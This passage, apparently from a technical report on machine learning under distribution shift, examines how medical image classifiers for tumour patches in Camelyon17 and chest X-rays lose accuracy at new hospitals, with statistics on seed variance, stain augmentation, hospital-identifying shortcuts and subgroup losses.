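Yu and colleagues suspect that shortcuts make models confidently wrong. For example, in a set of celebrity portraits where most blond people are women, models tend to label blond men as not blond with high confidence, so a confidence score doesn't reveal the error. To check this, they applied five of the algorithms to single classes of PACS, which are also subgroups but lack a strong shortcut, and the predictions worked well again. The portrait and X-ray test sets are small (180 and 661 images), so the exact correlations are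 uncertain.

Even with a perfect rank correlation, a hospital would learn only which model to prefer. It would still need labels for a sample of its own images to find out how many errors that model makes on its patients.

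## Tumour detection at an unseen hospital: the Camelyon17 test

Camelyon17, one of the WILDS datasets, includes pathologist-labelled images from a hospital outside the training data, so anyone can count a model's errors on them. The count varies widely between training runs and between hospitals. A 20 percent reduction in errors on this test can therefore be due to chance, although much larger and better-understood gains exist.

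Koh and colleagues presented WILDS in 2021 as a collection of distribution shifts that occur in practice, rather than artificial ones such as recoloured digits. They worked with experts from each field to choose the datasets, and required training data from several domains so that a method has some chance of learning what varies between them. They also supply software that loads the data and scores every model in the same way, and run a public leaderboard.

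### How the test works

Breast cancer often spreads to nearby lymph nodes first. Laboratories cut the nodes into thin sections, stain them so that the cells become visible, and scan them as *whole-slide images*, which can take up several gigabytes each. In the original Camelyon17 challenge, teams had to determine each patient's cancer stage, and slides from all five hospitals appeared in both the training and the test data. Koh and colleagues simplified the task by cutting the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The model has to decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. They then divided the patches by hospital:

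| Part of the data | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | First three | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | First three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | Fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| OOD test | Fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

All five hospitals are in the Netherlands. Koh and colleagues kept the fifth for testing because its patches looked the most different from the rest. Such differences are easy to see in sample images from *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), where Camelyon tissue from Utrecht is markedly more purple than the same kind of tissue from Nijmegen.

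For the baseline, Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch for five passes through the training data and kept the version with the highest accuracy at the fourth hospital. They repeated this with ten random seeds, and did the same for CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across seeds.

| Patches from | Standard training | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
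|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals (ID) | 93.2 ± 5.2% | 93.7 ± 5.2% | 91.6 ± 7.7% | 95.4 ± 3.6% |
| Validation hospital | 84.9 ± 3.1% | 85.5 ± 2.2% | 86.2 ± 1.4% | 86.2 ± 1.4% |
| Test hospital | 70.3 ± 6.4% | 68.4 ± 7.3% | 64.2 ± 8.1% | 59.5 ± 7.7% |

### What the choice of hospital does to the result

With standard training, the networks misclassify 6.8 percent of patches from the training hospitals, 15.1 percent from the fourth hospital and 29.7 percent from the fifth. The reported error rate at a new hospital is therefore either roughly double the rate at the training hospitals or more than quadruple it, depending on which hospital the testers report.

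Part of the difference between the two held-out hospitals comes from model selection, since Koh and colleagues kept the version that did best at the fourth hospital. But a difference remains without that advantage. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a rerun of the baseline in which the network was trained for longer and selected on ID data alone. It classified 96.6 percent of ID patches correctly, and 78.7 and 67.3 percent of patches at the two held-out hospitals.

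Which method looks better can also depend on the hospital. CORAL's error rate is 9 percent lower than that of standard training at the fourth hospital (13.8 against 15.1 percent) but 36 percent higher at the fifth (40.5 against 29.7 percent). The difference at the fourth hospital is small enough to be chance, but the difference at the fifth is more than three times its standard error.

### A 20 percent reduction against the variation between seeds

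Suppose a new method really cuts the 29.7 percent error at the test hospital by 20 percent, to 23.8 percent. This 5.9-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, two networks trained the same way but with different seeds differ by about 7.2 points on average.

Averaging over several seeds reduces this noise. If both methods have the same standard deviation s, and the researchers train n networks with each, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

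s × √(2/n)

With s = 6.4 points, the standard error of the difference is 5.2 points with three seeds per method and 2.9 points with ten. The better method would score below the worse one in about one comparison out of eight with three seeds, and about one out of fifty with ten. Even with ten seeds, a measured gain of 5.9 points would have a 95 percent confidence interval that just includes zero.

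Koh and colleagues therefore ask for ten seeds on Camelyon17, against three on the other WILDS datasets. Reporting the average matters as much as the number of runs, because the best of ten seeds will lie about 9.8 points above the average by chance. A team that compared its best run with the baseline's average could report a 33 percent reduction in error without having improved anything. Developers also can't reliably identify the good seeds beforehand. Koh and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy at the validation hospital differed widely at the test hospital.

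### Why more seeds cannot replace more hospitals

More seeds give a more precise answer about one hospital. A buyer usually wants to know what the method will do at other hospitals, and its benefit may differ between them. If τ is the standard deviation of the true gain between hospitals and H is the number of test hospitals, the variance of the estimated average gain is roughly

2s²/n + τ²/H

Only the first term shrinks with more seeds. If τ is 5 points, for example, the standard error with one test hospital is 5.8 points with ten seeds per method and still 5.0 points with a thousand. One hospital is not enough to estimate τ, but 5 is plausible, since CORAL was 1.3 points more accurate than standard training at the fourth hospital and 10.8 points less accurate at the fifth.

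The number of slides also limits the evidence. The test set has 85,054 patches, but patches from one slide share a patient, a staining batch and a scan, so a network that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify others. The effective sample size accounts for this. It is N / (1 + (k − 1)r), where N is the number of patches, k the number per slide, and r the correlation between errors on the same slide. With ten slides of equal size and r = 0.1, the test set measures a model's accuracy about as precisely as 100 independent patches would. When two models classify the same patches, some of this shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. But if one method suits the colouring of a few large slides, running more seeds won't show whether its advantage holds on other slides.

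One improvement is to treat each hospital in turn as the unseen one. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained classifiers on one Camelyon17 hospital at a time and tested them on each of the other four, which gives 20 pairs. The results are not independent, because each hospital occurs in eight pairs and all five are in one country, but they do show how much a result depends on the direction of transfer. Tumour content also varied widely between slides. When Koyun considered splitting the data within a hospital by whole slide, the share of tumour patches in the resulting parts ranged from 0.1 to 83 percent.

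### Measuring the ID baseline at the test hospital

The fall from 93.2 to 70.3 percent may not be due entirely to the change of hospital, because the two figures come from different sets of patches. If tumours at the fifth hospital are harder for any model to recognise, wherever it was trained, the 22.9-point gap exaggerates the effect of the shift. The ID figure may also be too high, since the ID validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches.

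Koh and colleagues argue that the ID baseline should instead come from the test hospital's own data. Ideally, they would train one network on the three original hospitals and another on an equally large set from the fifth, then test both on the same patches from the fifth. The fifth hospital has only ten slides, which is too few for that, so they moved one randomly chosen slide into the training set. It held about 6 percent of the test patches. Accuracy on the other nine slides was 71.0 percent with the original training data and 82.9 percent with the extra slide.

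The increase of 11.9 points is about three times its standard error. It suggests that many of the errors come from the shift, because the network classified the same patches more accurately after training on a little data from that hospital. Koh and colleagues expect more slides to raise accuracy further, so 82.9 percent is probably too low an in-distribution baseline.

How large a gain looks depends on the baseline. An improvement of 5.9 points closes 26 percent of the 22.9-point gap, but half of the 11.9-point gap. A hospital that plans to use such a model could also label some of its own data. In the experiment, adding one labelled slide from the new site cut the error by 41 percent, about twice the reduction in the example above. The experiment tested only one slide, and a different one might have helped less.

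### Stain augmentation: a gain with an understood cause

Pathologists usually stain tissue with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The shades depend on the chemicals, the staining procedure and the scanner. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that the shades also correlate with the label in this test's training data. A network can therefore learn to treat a shade as a sign of tumour, and it will then make errors at a hospital where that shade does not correlate with tumour.

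*Stain augmentation* removes this shortcut by randomly changing the strength of the two stains in each training patch while leaving the cell shapes unchanged. The shade then no longer helps to predict the label, so the network has to use other features. Gao and colleagues compared one version, Stain Color Jitter, with several alternatives on the official WILDS split. The ± figures here are standard errors.

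| Training | Training hospitals (ID) | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.3 ± 2.0% | 65.2 ± 2.6% |
| CORAL | 92.3 ± 1.1% | 62.3 ± 3.0% |
| RandAugment (general random changes to images) | 94.9 ± 1.0% | 75.3 ± 1.7% |
| Stain Color Jitter | 96.7 ± 0.1% | 90.5 ± 0.9% |

Stain Color Jitter cut the error at the test hospital from 34.8 to 9.5 percent, a relative reduction of 73 percent. The difference of 25.3 percentage points is about nine times its standard error, so variation between random seeds can't explain it. The error is also 62 percent lower than with RandAugment, the strongest alternative.

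Gao and colleagues also explain why extra patches from the same hospitals would not have had this effect. In a simplified linear model with unlimited data from each hospital, they prove that the avoidable error of standard training at new hospitals is at least

C × (1 − D/p)

where D is the number of training hospitals, p is the number of independent ways in which hospitals differ (with D smaller than p), and C depends on how large and how relevant the differences are. With three hospitals and 30 such ways, 90 percent of C remains however many patches each hospital supplies. Randomising the irrelevant differences reduces p to the differences that matter. The avoidable error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once there are enough hospitals. Three are too few for that guarantee to apply, so the theory accounts for the direction of the gain on Camelyon17, not its size.

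Some differences between hospitals are useful and should stay in the images. Most patients at two of the training hospitals had an earlier stage of cancer, while nearly half at the third had a later stage, and stage affects how tumours look. In the same linear model, a method that randomises everything that varies between hospitals discards this kind of information, and its error does not fall as hospitals are added.

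Stain augmentation also helped on other data. *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019) covers four pathology tasks with data from nine centres, and recommends colour augmentation for all of them. One of its datasets uses the same Camelyon17 slides, with one hospital for training and the others for testing. Koh and colleagues report that specialised stain augmentation can close the gap between ID and OOD accuracy in that setting. A hospital whose slides differ mainly in colour has good reason to expect fewer errors from this method. It has less reason to expect this if its patients are older or sicker, or have a cancer subtype that is rare in the training data, because colour augmentation does not address those differences.

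Colour methods work so well here that Koh and colleagues keep two leaderboard tracks. Teams may not use colour-specific techniques or pretrained networks on the first, which is meant to measure general-purpose algorithms, but may use both on the second. A record score on the first track can reflect a real advance in algorithms and still be far below the score a hospital could get with stain augmentation.

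Newer papers should therefore take stain augmentation as their baseline. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) does so when testing a method called CASA, which searches for the stain changes that most degrade the network's predictions, within a range calibrated on differences between centres. Over five seeds, CASA reached 93.9 ± 1.6 percent accuracy, compared with 88.4 ± 7.3 percent for a strong version of ordinary stain augmentation and 63.9 ± 11.3 percent for standard training. Hong scored accuracy by slide instead of by patch, so these figures are not comparable with those above. CASA's error is 47 percent lower than that of ordinary stain augmentation, but if the ± figures are standard deviations, the gain of 5.5 points is only about 1.6 times its standard error. There is stronger evidence that CASA's accuracy varies less between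 seeds, which also benefits a hospital that will install a single trained network.

### Scores of large pretrained models

Large pretrained networks have removed most of the original error. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the three training hospitals, and it classified 96.0 percent of the test hospital's patches correctly, or 97.1 percent with Stain Color Jitter. This accuracy also shows that the patches are not intrinsically too hard to classify, a possibility the mixed-training comparison had left open.

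Variation between seeds is a smaller problem at this error level. Stain Color Jitter lowered CLIP's error from 4.0 to 2.9 percent, a relative reduction of just over a quarter. Without it, the standard deviation between seeds was only about 0.4 points, compared with 6.4 for the original baseline. The main limit is now the number of slides and hospitals rather than the number of seeds. A 20 percent reduction from 4.0 percent amounts to about 680 patches, and one slide with a large tumour could supply them all.

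Many laboratories now start from a *pathology foundation model*, a network trained on a large archive of tissue images, mostly without labels. The model converts each patch into a list of numbers, called *features*, and the laboratory trains a small classifier on them. Koyun compared seven such models, with CLIP as a general-purpose reference. On PCam, a similar dataset from two hospitals, classifiers trained on 1 percent of the labels had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random tumour patch higher than a random normal one. PCam does not test how well a classifier works at a new hospital.

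Recent results on Camelyon17 often depart from the WILDS protocol. Koyun trained on one hospital at a time. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) trains on two of the three training hospitals and uses the third for in-distribution results. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) keeps the official split but starts from the features of Phikon, a pathology foundation model, so its results are not meant as a standard leaderboard entry. Comparing these results with the original baseline's 70.3 percent would mix the effects of the method, the pretraining and the choice of hospitals.

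### Do pathology models still encode the hospital of origin?

A model can do well at a new hospital and still carry information about where each slide came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked for this in ten models. They used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, taken from a public cancer archive instead of Camelyon17. For every patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features, and calculated a *robustness index*:

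R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

R is 1.2 if 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours have its cancer type and 25 come from its centre. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. UNI2-h scored 0.93. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, which made it less robust than its predecessor, Phikon, at 0.84. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features predicted the centre correctly for 99.3 percent of patches and the cancer type for 83.0 percent.

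A classifier can ignore information about the hospital, so de Jong and colleagues tested whether that information caused errors. They classified each patch by a vote of its nearest neighbours and examined the wrong votes. If the hospital had no effect, about 20 percent of those votes would have come from patches from the same hospital. For Phikon-v2, over 95 percent of the wrong votes among the closest neighbours did, so the classifier had confused different cancers because their slides came from the same hospital.

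A larger benchmark, PathoROB, produced similar results in June 2026. It covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with the company Aignostics and others. The developers tested 20 foundation models and could identify the hospital of origin with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. On Camelyon patches, Phikon-v2's features clustered mainly by hospital, while Virchow2's clustered first by tumour or normal tissue and then by hospital. In one case, a model confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

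The danger is greatest when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, for example when a cancer centre supplies most of the tumours and a general hospital most of the healthy tissue. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports that as this correlation was increased step by step, accuracy on whole slides fell across models and datasets. The official Camelyon17 test is not suited to finding this fault, because every hospital contributes equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. A model that scores 97 percent on it could therefore still fail badly if it were trained on less balanced data.

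Newer and larger models have reduced the problem. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that twelve pathology foundation models consistently outperformed older networks under eleven realistic changes to the images, though mid-sized models did as well as the largest. In PathoROB, models trained on more data tended to be more robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 for this trend and PathoROB scores from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. PathoROB's index runs from 0 to 1, so these scores are not comparable with Virchow2's earlier score of 1.2.

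Additional training can raise the index further. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports an average increase from 0.72 to 0.87 over ten models, and better results on other pathology benchmarks. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), the index rose for every model, most on the Camelyon data, and levelled off at about 0.9. The index is based on which patches have similar features, so an increase of about a fifth, from 0.72 to 0.87, does not mean that the models miss a fifth fewer tumours.

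Laboratories can also leave the foundation model unchanged and change how they train the classifier on top of it. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) applies this approach to features from eight foundation models, using 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients. The researchers added a penalty for sensitivity to technical differences between images. The classifiers became much less sensitive to these differences and more accurate.

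## Chest X-ray diagnosis across hospitals: shortcuts and hidden subgroups

Chest X-rays, like tissue slides, carry traces of the hospital that made them. Hospitals differ in their scanners, in how staff position patients, and in the metal markers that label the left or right side of the body. If they also differ in the share of patients who are ill, a network can score well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. Two studies, from 2018 and 2020, showed this for pneumonia and COVID-19. Later work examines whether a good average at a single new hospital can hide groups of patients for whom the more accurate models do worse.

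### Pneumonia detectors at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2 percent of images) than at the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1.2 percent) or in a network of hospitals in Indiana (1.0 percent). The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table shows each model's AUROC, which is the share of pairs (one X-ray with pneumonia, one without) in which the model gives the X-ray with pneumonia the higher score.

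| Training images | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of five comparisons, models did significantly better on new patients from their own training hospitals than on patients from elsewhere. The two exceptions were models trained at a single hospital and tested on patients in Indiana, where there were only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a sizeable drop.

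The pooled test shows how a large gain can arise without better diagnosis. Adding NIH images to the Mount Sinai training data halved the share of wrongly ordered pairs on that test, from 13.8 to 6.9 percent. Within Mount Sinai the share fell only from 19.8 to 19.5 percent, and within NIH from 28.3 to 26.7 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from pairs of patients at different hospitals. In roughly 73 percent of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH, so a model can order them correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues checked this with a trivial model that ignored the image and scored each patient by the hospital's pneumonia prevalence, and it reached an AUROC of 0.861.

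A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95 percent of NIH images and 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai images. The metal markers were a strong clue, but covering them would not have prevented the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

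To test whether differences in prevalence lead a network to use these clues, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5 percent in every group, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC at the training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
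| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The share of wrongly ordered pairs falls by 61 percent at the training hospitals between the balanced group and the last one, but rises by about a third in Indiana. The size of that rise is uncertain because there are few Indiana cases, but none of the gain at the training hospitals carried over to Indiana.

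The same shortcut can exist inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1 percent on the wards and 32.8 percent in the emergency department.

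### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the data source

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Images of the new disease were scarce, so developers often took positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another. Any systematic difference between the two collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays and tested them on outside data. Their first dataset combined 112,120 NIH images without COVID-19 with 408 images, most of them positive, from publication figures and websites. Their second came from a single Spanish region, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several. DeGrave and colleagues report that detectors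 trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from it and 0.76 on the second dataset. When they trained on the second dataset and tested on the first, the AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the detectors lost 47 and 60 percent of their advantage over guessing. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers work, said accuracy fell by half, but this is true only of the advantage over guessing. The second result surprised the researchers, who had expected images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

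They used three methods to find out what the detectors relied on:

- *Saliency maps* mark the pixels that most influence a prediction. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted side markers, image corners or the diaphragm.
- Generative networks altered negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. They changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also added or removed markers and changed the image borders. The detectors usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class.
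- The researchers edited images by hand. Putting the marker from a positive image on a negative one raised the predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to one in two. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, very few had as large an effect.

The editing results varied and come from a few images. The model still gave the positive image in the same swap a 99 percent chance of COVID-19 after it lost its marker. In another pair, where the saliency maps had not highlighted the markers, swapping them had no more effect than swapping random patches. The edits therefore show that a marker can determine a prediction, but not how often this happens.

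DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop. The gap remained when they used simpler networks, and also when they counted patients as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 on their X-rays. With that stricter definition, the AUROC was 0.973 on internal images and 0.74 on external ones.

An external test can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both sites, a detector that relies on it will keep part of its score. The external figure of 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the detector recognised the disease itself.

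These failures may have harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every institution contributing to a future dataset supply both positive and negative cases. Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that image sharpness and contrast could be used to infer the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

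### OODSelect: searching for images that better models get wrong

In the COVID-19 study, the shortcuts showed up as a large drop in the overall score. Shortcuts are harder to notice if they fail for only some patients at the new hospital. In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues introduced OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for images that do not follow "accuracy on the line", the usual tendency of models with higher in-distribution accuracy to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

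The method starts with many models trained on the same data, which for chest X-rays meant 1,800 models with different architectures, pretraining and settings. Each model predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four public sources (CheXpert, ChestX-ray8, PadChest and VinDr-CXR), and the OOD test set was a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, with 71,433 images from one institution.

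The researchers then recorded every answer in a table Z, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i classified image j correctly and 0 if it did not. To describe a subset of S images, they gave each image a value sⱼ, which is 1 if the subset includes the image and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of model i on the subset is

Aᵢ(s) = (Zᵢ₁s₁ + Zᵢ₂s₂ + … + Zᵢₙsₙ) / S

where n is the number of test images. OODSelect looks for the subset on which the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and Aᵢ(s) is lowest. An image that mainly the better models get right raises the correlation, and one that mainly the weaker models get right lowers it. An image that every model gets wrong has no such effect.

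There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The method therefore lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, and adjusts the values step by step to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, A(s)) + λ(S − (s₁ + … + sₙ))²

The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size, and λ sets how strictly. The correlation uses probit-transformed accuracies, as in accuracy on the line. The researchers ran the search on 60 percent of the models, used 20 percent to choose its settings, and calculated the final correlation on the remaining 20 percent, about 360 models.

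On the whole X-ray test set, the correlation was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77 percent of the total, it was −0.60, so models with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse on most of the test set. The paper's detailed results give 0.85 and −0.46 for the same two sets, a discrepancy that leaves the sign unchanged. They also include two controls, random images and the images that the most models misclassified:

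| Images selected | OODSelect | Random images | Most misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Random subsets behave like the whole test set, so a smaller sample alone does not reverse the correlation. Subsets of the most misclassified images show a moderate reversal at 5,000 images but none at 30,000 or more, so general difficulty can't explain the reversal in the large subsets.

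The subset differed from the full test set in sex, race and how many patients had support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers. The label "Pleural Other", which covers less common disorders of the lining around the lungs, applied to 68 percent of the subset and 61 percent of the full set. Since 38 percent of the full set had no finding, these percentages probably count only images for which the label was recorded. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and an enlarged central chest area. The difference in percentages supports this conclusion only weakly, because it describes who is in the subset, not how accurately the models diagnosed each group.

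### How far to trust a subset found by search

A search through 71,433 images will find some that the better models in the search got wrong by chance. If the subset reflected only such errors, the held-out models would not repeat them, and the correlation would return to its usual positive value. Similar networks could appear on both sides of the split, so the researchers also repeated the test with entirely different architecture families. The correlation changed in strength but remained negative for chest X-rays.

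However, the images are the same in both stages. The results on held-out models show that other networks trained on these four sources make the same errors on these patients. They don't show that the next 70,000 patients would include a similar group, or that a hospital could recognise its members in advance. A stronger test would use half of the patients to define the group in clinical terms, such as a particular pleural disease, and then measure accuracy for that group in the other half.

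The 77 percent figure is also easy to misread. The search can fill a subset with images on which ID accuracy makes no difference, so a minority of the 55,000 images could produce the negative correlation. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. If accuracy on the subset fell steadily from 80.2 to 80.0 percent as ID accuracy rose from 75 to 85 percent, the correlation would be close to −1, but only two patients in a thousand would be affected.

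Shortcuts are not the only possible cause. The result is probably not due to better models calling more images normal, because the subset would then have a larger share of abnormal images, and 39 percent of it had no finding, almost the same as in the full set. Differences in labelling are harder to exclude. Zech and colleagues had counted an X-ray as positive at Mount Sinai if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other hospitals. A model that learns one hospital's rule more exactly will have more of its answers counted as wrong at a hospital with another rule. The control with misclassified images does not test for this, because the images affected by labelling differences need not be the ones that most models get wrong.

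The reversal was much smaller or less certain on some other datasets. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. It also includes the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| OOD test set | Subset | Share of test set | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Tissue slides, fifth Camelyon17 hospital | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
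| Tissue slides, fourth Camelyon17 hospital | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

For sketches and the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, the rank correlation is positive, so a few extreme models may explain the reversal. The X-ray result is more robust, with a rank correlation of −0.87 at 50,000 images.

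Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a feature which improves accuracy across a whole new hospital can still harm the patients for whom it fails, and that a broad average hides this harm. Some researchers would say that such a feature is useful and should not count as spurious. Both points can be true of the same model. A hospital may reasonably prefer the model with fewer errors overall, but it needs to know which patients that model will make more errors on.

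### A 20 percent average gain with more missed disease

Suppose a hospital compares an old and a new model on 10,000 X-rays, and every patient belongs to one of three groups. The numbers are invented.

| Group | X-rays | Errors, old model | Errors, new model | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 6,000 | 480 (8%) | 330 (5.5%) | −31% |
| Lung disease | 3,000 | 360 (12%) | 270 (9%) | −25% |
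| Pleural disease | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 200 (20%) | +25% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 800 (8%) | −20% |

The total error falls by 20 percent, but the model misses 40 more patients with pleural disease. As with roadworks in the earlier driving example, counting errors by diagnosis reveals this loss in the existing test results. Most of the improvement comes from 150 fewer false alarms, which may matter less to patients than the additional missed diagnoses.

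A hospital needs enough patients in the affected group to detect such a loss. With 100 pleural cases, the standard error of the difference between 16 and 20 percent would be about 5.4 points if each model saw different patients, so a rise of 4 points could easily be chance. The difference would be twice its standard error with about 740 cases per model. Testing both models on the same patients usually reduces the number needed. The hospital also has to choose the groups in advance, since comparing dozens of them will produce some apparent losses by chance.

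### Results at new sites

Some models lose little accuracy at new hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviews six studies of CT and MRI models, most of which lost little at new sites. A chest CT model that distinguished COVID-19, influenza and normal scans had an AUROC of 0.91 internally and 0.90 externally. A commercial prostate MRI system dropped from 0.95 to 0.91. In a multiple sclerosis study, adding artificially generated images to the training data raised the external AUROC from 0.836 to 0.933, which means 59 percent fewer pairs of positive and negative cases were ranked in the wrong order. But six studies are a small sample, the scans are not X-rays, and overall scores like these can't reveal a loss in a subgroup.

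A commercial pneumonia detector did well on chest X-rays from 948 emergency patients with shortness of breath. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2022), it had an AUROC of 0.923, found 95.4 percent of the cases that two radiologists identified, and correctly cleared 66 percent of the other patients.

X-ray models can also lose accuracy within a single institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model with an AUROC of 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended to January 2022. The two periods overlap, so time may not be the only cause.

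*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcut learning also occurs with other diseases and that adding more images does not necessarily prevent it. The paper presents a tool that checks X-ray collections for potential problems before training and suggests images for manual review.

Targeted retraining can recover some of the loss. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) presents ModelAuditor, a system based on a language model. The system simulates likely changes in equipment and patients, then recommends changes to training. Its developers tested it on tissue slides, skin photographs and chest X-rays, and report that it recovered 15 to 25 percent of the performance lost under real shifts. This is not the same as reducing errors by 15 to 25 percent. If a model's accuracy drops from 90 to 80 percent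 at a new hospital, recovering a fifth of the loss raises accuracy to 82 percent. The error rate then falls from 20 to 18 percent, a 10 percent reduction.

### Validating at each site, and again later

A single external test covers one set of scanners, patients and labelling rules at one time. Each of these can change the result, which is the argument for local validation. When Zech and colleagues set the Mount Sinai model's threshold to detect about 95 percent of pneumonia cases at each test site, the model correctly cleared 43 percent of patients without pneumonia at Mount Sinai, 18 percent at NIH and 9 percent in Indiana. An Indiana hospital using it this way would have received false alarms for nine out of ten patients without pneumonia, a rate that cannot be read from the model's AUROC of 0.756.

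Even if a detector works equally well everywhere, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common the disease is. The emergency study's figures imply that about 59 percent of its patients had signs of pneumonia, and 80 percent of the detector's alarms were correct. In a clinic where 5 percent of patients have such signs, only about 13 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

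The main objection to local validation is how much work it takes. Indiana's 3,807 images contained so few pneumonia cases that the 95 percent confidence interval for the Mount Sinai model ran from 0.674 to 0.838. Halving its width would take about four times as many cases, or 15,000 images at the same prevalence. A hospital can reduce the work by collecting known cases, measuring errors separately for patients with and without the disease, and weighting the results by its own prevalence. Those cases must resemble the ones it normally sees, because a collection of obvious pneumonias would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

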